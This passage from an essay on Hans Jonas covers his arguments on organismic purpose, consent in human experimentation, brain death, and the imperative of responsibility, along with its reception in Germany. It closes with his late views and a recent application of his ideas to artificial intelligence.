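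Jonas answered in 1953 in "A Critique of Cybernetics", which became another chapter of the book. He wrote that a torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship but has no purpose of its own. It has counterparts to a cat's eyes and muscles, but none to the hunger that makes the cat use them to catch mice. A cat starves if it keeps missing, while a torpedo has nothing to lose by missing and is destroyed when it succeeds.

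This seems right about torpedoes, but it is hard to explain why need should make anything matter to the creature that has it. A candle flame also keeps its shape while its material changes, and it goes out when the wax is gone, but nobody thinks this matters to the flame. Jonas could answer that a flame does nothing to find more wax, while even a bacterium swims toward sugar. But a torpedo also steers toward a target. If neither need nor steering is enough for purpose on its own, Jonas has to explain why the two together would be. He would also have to say whether a machine with both, one that had to find its own fuel and rebuild its own parts, would have purpose.

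His best answer is that we know the connection from inside. The cognitive scientist Di Paolo explains that, for Jonas, only a disembodied mind could treat the unity of an organism as just a convenient way of describing particles. We are organisms ourselves, and when we are hungry we do not infer that food matters to us. This is persuasive for dogs, whose bodies and behavior resemble ours. For bacteria, Jonas relied on evolution. He argued that if human feeling developed from simpler life without a break, any later starting point for it would be arbitrary. But continuous development doesn't show that bacteria have feeling, since backbones also developed without a break and bacteria don't have them. Lore's 1944 objection, that people put the meaning into nature and then believe they found it there, is strongest for such simple organisms.

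The argument still has admirers. Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines*, by a theoretical physicist, uses it against the view that life is only complicated molecular machinery. Jonas took it further in the book's epilogue, where he proposed that ethics needs a basis in nature as a whole, not only in human beings, but he did not say what such an ethics would require people to do.

### Whom to ask first

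Medicine gave Jonas the occasion to be more definite. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, described twenty-two American experiments whose subjects had not understood the risks or did not even know they were taking part. *Hans Jonas and the Ethics of Human Subjects Research* (2020) records that the president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a working group on the subject, also in 1966. The Academy asked Jonas to comment as a philosopher, and he gave his lecture in September 1968. In its opening pages, included in the 1976 reprint of *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, he admits to a layman's hesitation and says that he lost his initial "feeling of moral rectitude" on reading the researchers' own writing.

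Jonas thought the particular wrong of an experiment is that it turns a person into a sample, a thing that others act on to learn about other cases. Even a conscripted soldier is better off in this respect, because he still acts, and in real events. Most people would object instead that an experiment uses its subjects as a means to an end, but Jonas pointed out that people use each other as means all the time. Signing a consent form permits the wrong of being made a sample but does not remove it. Jonas thought the subject must share the aim of the research so fully that it becomes the subject's own cause.

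This gave him an order for recruiting research subjects. Researchers should volunteer first, because they understand the experiment best and most want to know the result. They should then recruit people who are educated enough to understand it, have a strong motive for helping and are free to refuse. They should turn last to the poor, the sick and prisoners, although these groups are the easiest to recruit. Jonas was especially wary of asking patients, who depend on their doctors and want to please them. He thought patients should take part, if at all, only in research on their own disease.

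The President's Council on Bioethics spent a morning on the lecture in its session *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2002). One member recalled two doctors from Johns Hopkins who had done what Jonas recommended. Jesse Lazear died in the yellow fever experiments, and the surgeon William Halsted became addicted to cocaine after testing it on himself as an anesthetic. The geneticist Janet Rowley objected that Jonas had forgotten cancer patients who have tried every standard treatment and beg for something new. She said such patients had made the successes against childhood leukemia possible.

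Another member replied that when the tried treatments have failed, Jonas does not count an untried one as an experiment on the patient. That answers part of Rowley's objection, but early cancer trials are often hard to classify this way. A law professor on the council cited a review that put the chance of direct benefit in such trials, defined only as tumor shrinkage, at 4 to 6 percent, while many participants believe the trial will help them. Patients who believe this have not adopted the researcher's cause, so Jonas's worry applies to exactly the people Rowley had in mind. His rule works less well for children. A four-year-old with leukemia cannot identify with the aims of research, and if nobody may experiment on children, doctors will have to treat them by guesswork.

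Jonas accepted that his rules would slow medicine down. He argued that society may demand sacrifices to avert a disaster, whereas improving on the present state of things is admirable but optional. Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing* quotes him as saying that our descendants have "a right to be left an unplundered planet" but no right to new miracle cures. In his view, we have not wronged them if they still have arthritis. The remark about the planet was an aside when the lecture appeared in print in 1969, but it contains much of his later ethics.

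### When is a patient dead?

Beecher also chaired a Harvard committee that, a month before the lecture, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion of death. Until then doctors had judged death by the heart and lungs, but a respirator could now keep both working after the brain had stopped for good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, the motives included the cost of care, doubts about treatment that didn't help the patient, and the new interest in transplanting organs. Beecher wrote that society could "ill afford to discard" the organs of hopelessly unconscious patients.

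Jonas accepted switching off the respirator and letting such a patient die, but he objected to declaring the patient dead and then leaving the machine on so that surgeons could remove organs in the best possible condition. Under the old definition, this would have been vivisection. He argued that nobody knows exactly where the line between life and death is, and that people who need organs should not be the ones to draw it. Palmieri shows that he also saw the proposal as a return to the old division between soul and body, with the brain in place of the soul. In his biology, a person is a whole organism, and a living body remains part of who someone is after the mind has gone.

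Jonas's opponents can also use his biology against him. If an organism is something that keeps itself going, they can argue that a body on a respirator is no longer one, because a machine keeps it going. Jonas could reply that the respirator only moves air in and out, while the body still uses the oxygen and maintains its own tissues. A polio patient in an iron lung also depends on a machine to breathe and is no less alive. This is a good reply, but Jonas lost the dispute in practice. American states began writing brain death into law in 1970, and transplant surgery now relies on it.

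The lecture brought Jonas new colleagues. In 1969 he became a fellow of the new Hastings Center, a research institute near New York that studied ethical questions in medicine and biology. His wife Lore recalled that its scientists and humanists, "amazingly enough, listened to one another".

### What earlier ethics took for granted

In September 1972 Jonas addressed a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles. The published version, *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. Man crosses the winter sea, nets fish, tames horses and wears away the Earth with his plows year after year, yet Sophocles also calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas argues that the Greeks felt free to treat the sea and the soil as they liked because they did not believe they could do lasting harm to either. They thought morality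 was needed only in the city, which people had made and could ruin.

He finds four assumptions behind the ethics that grew up in that city. Dealings with nature were morally neutral, except in medicine. Morality concerned what human beings did to one another. Human nature was fixed, and no craft could remake it. Finally, the good or harm of an action fell on people nearby, who were alive at the same time and usually knew each other. "Love thy neighbor" fits this description, and so does Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. Such an ethics did not need experts. Kant thought ordinary people could tell right from wrong without science or philosophy, and nobody blamed them for distant effects they could not have foreseen.

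Jonas argues that technology has undermined all four. A family that heats its house with coal does no visible wrong, and its one stove has a negligible effect. But the effects of millions of stoves add up over generations and may be irreversible. Each generation also acts in a world that earlier technology has already altered, so past experience is a poor guide. People therefore have a duty to find out what their actions will lead to, but they can't fully carry it out because their power to act grows faster than their ability to predict. Jonas concludes that admitting this ignorance is part of the new ethics and a reason for restraint.

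The assumption about human nature fails for a different reason. Jonas knew from his work on medicine that people were themselves becoming objects of technology. Biologists hoped to slow aging, and he asked whether that would be good for the species. Abolishing death would mean abolishing birth too, and the world would lose what Arendt called natality, the arrival of people who see everything for the first time. He also asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, and who would have the right to redesign human heredity. Earlier moralists had no answers because nobody could do these things yet.

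Jonas overstates the break with the past. Plato's *Critias* describes hills in Attica that had lost their trees and soil until they resembled the bones of a wasted body, so Plato knew that land could be ruined. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the happiness of future people counts as much as ours, and that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable from a utilitarian point of view. Jonas's list of traditional maxims contains nothing utilitarian. But Plato was writing about one region and Sidgwick was testing a theory, and neither had reason to think that a government might have to decide whether humanity would continue. Jonas was more convincing when he said that such decisions now fall to public policy, and that elected governments are badly placed to make them because "the non-existent has no lobby".

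Jonas offered a new imperative, to protect the permanence of genuine human life, but admitted that he could not yet justify it, telling his audience, "And here is where I get stuck." Through the same science that gave them their technological powers, people had come to believe that nature contains no values, and then that human beings, as part of nature, contain none either. He doubted that ethics could restrain such powers without some sense of the sacred, but philosophers could not restore religion on demand.

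This is Jonas's own account of how his subjects belong together, and it explains more than Lore Jonas's division of his work into past, present and future. He had found the idea of a world without value in the Gnostics and again in Heidegger, and in *The Phenomenon of Life* he had tried to show that living things contradict it. Now he needed that conclusion for a practical purpose, but in the 1973 essay he claims only that natural science "may not tell the whole story about Nature". Even if every organism has a stake in its own survival, that does not by itself give anyone else a duty to protect it, since a cholera bacterium has such a stake too. Jonas was sixty-nine and still needed an argument that would let him base an ethics on his biology.

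## What did The Imperative of Responsibility argue, and why did Germany honour him for it?

Jonas was about seventy when he began the book in which he tried to supply that argument. He wrote it in German after decades of working in English. Salamander writes in her foreword to Jonas's *Memoirs* that he chose German because he could say what he really wanted in his mother tongue and, at his age, was short of time. He warned readers in the preface that they might find the style old-fashioned. Arendt, who read a chapter before her death in 1975, told him it was "the book the good Lord had in mind when he made you".

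*Das Prinzip Verantwortung* came out in the fall of 1979. Its German publisher, Suhrkamp, puts sales at 200,000 copies on its page *Memoirs / Erinnerungen*, which is extraordinary for a dense work of metaphysics. Events earlier in the decade had prepared its readers. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, used computer models to argue that population and industry could not keep growing for another century on a finite planet. A year later Arab producers cut their oil deliveries, and West Germans had to leave their cars at home on four Sundays. Jonas attributed the book's sales to a general feeling that something could go wrong with humanity, rather than to his metaphysics, in a passage from his memoirs that Theis (2019) quotes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*.

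Jonas soon became a public figure in West Germany, while in America only specialists knew him. He held a guest professorship in Munich in 1983 and came back every summer. The journalist Harald von Troschke, known for his hour-long radio portraits, interviewed him in Heidelberg for a program broadcast in 1988 (Picht 2023, *Hans Jonas im Radiointerview*). According to a publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, members of the Bundestag argued over what his principle meant, and the politicians who drew on his ideas included Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher. The synopsis also traces the United Nations' idea of "sustainable development" to Jonas, which is doubtful because conservationists were already using the phrase in 1980. However, Volker Hauff, whom the synopsis also names among those politicians, sat on the UN commission that made the phrase famous in 1987.

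### Genuine human life

The imperative of responsibility requires that our actions have effects "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas meant it as a counterpart to Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on principles that everyone could follow. Someone who borrows money on a false promise fails Kant's test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe promises and the trick would stop working. Jonas thought that a generation which used up the Earth could pass the test, because wanting humanity to live splendidly for a while and then end involves no contradiction. In the 1973 essay, he had already concluded that the duty to let humanity continue lies outside any rule of consistency and needs a metaphysical basis.

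Kant's test also applies to what a person wills when choosing, regardless of the consequences. Jonas was concerned with real effects over long periods, so he addressed his imperative mainly to governments. He thought individuals could risk their own lives, as Achilles did in preferring a short and glorious life to a long and dull one, but that no generation may make that choice for all later generations.

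Jonas used the word "genuine" because he wanted more than humanity's bare survival. He proposed a heuristics of fear, in which we imagine the harm a technology could do in order to discover what we value. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. His example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are healthy, drugged and content. Most readers are appalled, and by asking themselves why, they may learn that they care about something besides contentment.

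The fear Jonas called for differs from the fear of violent death that Hobbes made the basis of politics. People fear a violent death naturally, but the fate of strangers two centuries from now worries them little. Jonas therefore spoke of two duties, first to imagine the distant effects of technology and then to let them move us. The forecasts need not be certain, since a reader can learn from Huxley's *Brave New World* even if the world it describes never comes about.

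Theis asks who has the authority to define "genuine human life", since Jonas never does. Theis suspects that the phrase rests on the biblical image of God. The difficulty is serious because people also recoil from things that are merely unfamiliar. Jonas said his imagined cases were illustrations, not proofs, but a reader frightened by them still needs another way to tell whether the fear is justified.

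### A bet with everyone's future

Jonas argued that we should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one when the whole of humanity is at stake. Suppose engineers offer a technology that has a 99.9 percent chance of making the whole human future twice as good and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. If the future without it is worth 100, success is worth 200 and extinction is worth nothing, the expected value of going ahead is 0.999 × 200 + 0.001 × 0, or 199.8. Anyone who maximizes expected value would accept, but Jonas would refuse, even though the good outcome is 999 times as likely as the bad one. Assigning the future a higher value doesn't change the calculation's result, because the expected value of the bet rises in proportion. If the future is worth a million, the bet is worth almost two million.

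His reason was that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never be gambled. He made an exception for averting the worst evils but, as in his lecture on medical experiments, not for mere improvements, which he thought were most of what technology offers. He also doubted that the odds were good. Evolution works in small steps and can withstand many mistakes, whereas engineers take large steps quickly, and once an industry depends on a technology, it is hard to abandon.

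Taken literally, the rule seems to forbid almost everything, since a determined pessimist can connect nearly any invention with the end of the world. Theis adds that Jonas says too little about technology's benefits, and that experts often disagree about its consequences. Jonas replied that the rule leaves ordinary risks alone, so a government may still weigh the deaths on a new road against its benefits. He was not against technology as such. He admitted to being one-sided, but appealed to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. He defended false alarms by writing, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and argued that it would be unjust to mock the prophets afterwards because things had turned out well. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, repeats this last point with approval.

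It is a fair answer to mockery, but it would excuse any prophet unless there is independent evidence that the warning changed what people did. Jonas also gave no probability below which a danger can be ignored. If the chance of extinction in the example were one in a trillion, he would still have to refuse, and few people would follow him. When every course of action carries some risk of extinction, including doing nothing, the rule gives no way to choose between them, so one has to compare probabilities. The rule is much more convincing when nobody knows the odds, which Jonas thought was usually the case with new technologies.

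In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) reports that Jonas is generally credited with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should act against serious dangers before the science is settled. Jonas never used the term, and West German law had required precautions against pollution since 1974, so he was justifying an existing practice.

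### The child and the purposes of nature

Jonas's model of responsibility is the newborn child, which cannot keep itself alive but is surrounded by adults who can. He thought that its mere breathing obliges them to look after it, without any contract or prospect of a return. Parents are responsible for the whole child, may not take a break from that responsibility, and should raise the child to be capable of responsibility itself. A statesman's position is similar, except that he has sought his power. He must not do anything that would prevent later statesmen from acting responsibly. Future generations, like the child, are entirely at our mercy and cannot repay us.

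Unlike a living child, future generations do not yet exist. Jonas accepted that a child has no right to exist before it does. If everyone now alive decided to have no children, they would violate nobody's rights by doing so. The duty to ensure that humanity continues therefore cannot be a duty to future people, and Jonas looked for its basis in nature.

Jonas begins with a hammer, whose purpose lies entirely with the people who make and use it. A court of law is also a human invention, but it works only if the judges themselves pursue its purpose. In walking, the legs serve a purpose that the walker chooses. Digestion serves the organism, though nobody intends it to. Relying on his earlier argument from the continuity of evolution, Jonas holds that purpose is really present even in digestion. He now adds that life itself is at least one purpose of nature.

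A creature with purposes can succeed or fail, so some things are good or bad for it. To derive a duty for anyone else from this, Jonas needs something that is good in itself. He argues that the capacity to have purposes is such a good, and says we know with "intuitive certainty" that it is infinitely better than a world without purpose. Something good in itself has a claim to exist, and any being that can recognize the claim and has the power to protect the thing ought to do so. Human beings are the only such creatures we know of, so their first duty is to ensure that creatures capable of responsibility continue to exist. This also resolves the difficulty about cholera, because Jonas values purposive life as a whole, so a doctor may kill the bacterium to save the patient.

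The standard objection is that we cannot infer how things ought to be from a description of how they are. David Hume made the point in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore later used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the related mistake of defining goodness as a natural property. Jonas replied that the objection works only if nature is free of values, and that philosophers had taken this assumption from the natural sciences without defending it. He also pointed to the newborn child as a case in which an "is" plainly contains an "ought".

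The first reply shows at most that nature might contain values. The second is more persuasive, but a critic can say that we already believe helpless creatures deserve help before we look at the newborn. Someone without that belief would be monstrous but would not have made a logical error. Jonas conceded in an endnote that his central axiom was "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it relies on a preference the reader already has. Theis concludes that Jonas never proves the axiom. This may not matter much to readers who share the preference, but Jonas had wanted more from metaphysics.

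Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas hoped to do without metaphysics. Their discourse ethics holds that norms are valid if everyone affected could agree to them in free argument. On this view, citizens who do not share Jonas's intuition have no reason to accept restrictions based on it. In *Laudatio*, a speech in Jonas's honor, the philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) replied that agreement does not make a false claim true, and that later generations will suffer the consequences of the error. An infant cannot take part in a discussion, but we must keep it alive so that one day it can.

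Spaemann is a little unfair here. In discourse ethics, the question is what everyone affected *could* accept, and an advocate can speak for an infant or for people not yet born. But no advocate can settle whether there should be future people, because unless the answer is yes, there is nobody to represent. Apel tried to solve this problem by arguing that anyone who argues seriously already presupposes a community of people who argue, and so has a duty to preserve it. That seems too strong, because two people can debate in good faith whether humanity should continue without assuming that it should.

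### Bloch, Marxism and tyranny

Jonas's German title is a retort to *The Principle of Hope* by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1885–1977). Bloch thought that human beings would become what they truly are only in a classless society, with technology turning nature into a home for them. Jonas objected that the Earth could not supply the abundance such a society would require. He also thought the ideal itself was false, because people in every age had been fully human.

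Jonas was nevertheless interested in socialism as a way to get people to consume less. Loehr (2024) notes in *Das Wesen das sich selbst vernichten kann* that at first sight Jonas considered it the more suitable system because it was closer to renunciation. In this part of the book, Jonas wrote that democracy was "at least temporarily" unfit for the hard policies ahead, and that he was reluctantly weighing forms of "tyranny". The phrase in the English edition is a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He even considered whether rulers might need Plato's noble lie, though he hoped that the grim truth could inspire people too.

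Jonas then examined real communist states and found that Marxists had at least as much faith in technology as capitalists. He ultimately preferred a free system on moral grounds, even where an unfree one would serve some important interests better, provided the free system could protect itself from its own excesses.

The political scientist Kerry Whiteside accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with a hypothetical communism. Dinneen defends Jonas by noting that he also discussed actual communist regimes, and reads the remarks on tyranny as the heuristics of fear applied to politics. On this reading, Jonas described a dictatorship so that readers would change their habits while they could still do so freely. That fits the book's conclusion but not all of its wording, because Jonas weighs one tyranny against another and seems to expect that he may have to choose between them.

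### The Peace Prize

In October 1987 the association of German publishers and booksellers gave Jonas its Peace Prize in Frankfurt. Spaemann remarked that Jonas would have had no chance if the prize depended on how often an author used the word "peace". He meant the peace that Augustine thought every living thing needs to exist, even in wartime. Technology was now endangering that peace, and Spaemann thought nobody had analyzed the danger more clearly or with less pathos than Jonas.

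Spaemann called the oil crisis the most important event in the intellectual history of the postwar years, because it had begun to destroy a belief in endless growth that technocrats and Marxists shared. He drew a new burden of proof from Jonas's ethics, arguing that "When in doubt, for life" should replace the modern principle "When in doubt, for freedom". Anyone planning something that might do large and irreversible damage would have to show that it was harmless. Nobody can strictly prove this, so someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

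Spaemann, a Catholic conservative, also used his speech to condemn abortion and described in vitro fertilization as an attack on human nature that had already begun. Millions of people have since been born through IVF, and nobody can tell them from anyone else. His warning is a good example of how the heuristics of fear can go wrong. The speech also helps explain Jonas's standing in Germany, since leading Social Democrats quoted him, yet he could appeal just as strongly to their opponents.

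The honor also had to do with the past. Spaemann recalled that Jonas had dedicated his second volume on Gnosticism to his mother, with the words "Auschwitz 1942". Jonas had once said that "we", the living, owed it to the murdered not to abandon the divine adventure on Earth. Spaemann said that no one in the hall would have had the right to include Jonas in that "we", and that Jonas had become a teacher of peace by including himself.

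Jonas called his own speech "Technology, Freedom and Duty". He started from the end of Goethe's *Faust*, where the dying hero imagines a free people on land won from the sea, with the flood raging outside the dikes. Jonas said that the flood now came from inside the dikes, and that the ocean needed protection from us more than we needed protection from it. He named the dangers of nuclear weapons, chemical and radioactive pollution, the exhaustion of nature by a growing population, and genetic engineering, which tempted people to improve their own species. He assumed, without repeating his argument for it, that his audience agreed life is good in itself, "against Schopenhauer, Buddhists, Gnostics and nihilists".

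Jonas held that the duty to consume less fell first on the rich industrial countries. He thought it would be obscene to preach conservation to the hungry, who destroy their land because they have no choice, though he expected poor countries to limit births in return for aid. He also argued that only political power could restrain technological power, because technological power is collective. People accused him of favoring dictatorship, but they had mistaken his warning about the "specter of tyranny" for a recommendation. He meant that an extreme emergency leaves no time for the slow procedures of democracy, so we must not let things get that far.

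Jonas also suggested what a democracy might do in the meantime. Well-informed people with no interests of their own to protect could educate the public, as some were already doing in Europe and America. A constitution could take new technologies with possibly irreversible effects out of the market and leave them to the legislature, which could approve them only after long moratoria and by qualified majorities. Any such technology would be forbidden unless the law expressly allowed it. Jonas said he was no expert and had taken the idea from people who were. It is still the best evidence against the charge, since it would restrict a government's freedom to act instead of extending it. But he admitted that it would apply only to new technologies. He did not know how to change the consumption habits behind the existing damage without causing mass unemployment.

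Jonas placed some of his hope in small catastrophes. He said that the reactor accident at Chernobyl in 1986 and the dying of the German forests had done more than all the sermons about foresight, and that further shocks might bring the capitalist West and the communist East together. From 1983 West Germany made its power stations filter out sulfur, and the forests did not die on the scale people had feared, partly because of the filters and partly because the forecasts had been too gloomy. But a shock can only help if it comes early enough, and Jonas had said at the start of the speech that the damage creeps up slowly and may be impossible to undo by the time it frightens people.

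At the end Jonas reconciled his principle of responsibility with Bloch's principle of hope. He thought humanity would probably have to live under the threat of disaster permanently and that any remedy would be piecemeal, but that awareness of the threat was itself a reason for hope. The hope was no longer for an earthly paradise, only for a world in which people could go on living with dignity, and he concluded, "That is the card I would like to bet on."

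### The last interview

In 1992 Jonas gave *Der Spiegel* an interview, later published in English as *Closer to the Bitter End* (Jonas, 2002). He was gloomier than he had been in Frankfurt, and said that human beings had spread too far and had already condemned too many species to extinction. He suspected that democracy as it then worked, with its short-term outlook, was not the right form of government in the long run, and he took it for granted that individuals would have to give up some freedoms. Theis notes that Jonas did not contradict the interviewer's suggestion that neither democracy nor the market economy had room for his ethics. This makes it harder to accept that he had meant the remarks on tyranny purely as a warning. But he did not recommend a dictatorship, and said he did not know how to avert the danger. He died in New Rochelle on February 5, 1993.

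Philosophers concerned with the distant future still draw on Jonas. Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, combines his imperative with the work of Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom on future generations and human extinction, and applies it to artificial intelligence, which was not among the dangers Jonas named in Frankfurt. The combination is uneasy because it uses expected-value calculations to support prioritizing the long-term future, and such calculations would justify the bet that Jonas refused.
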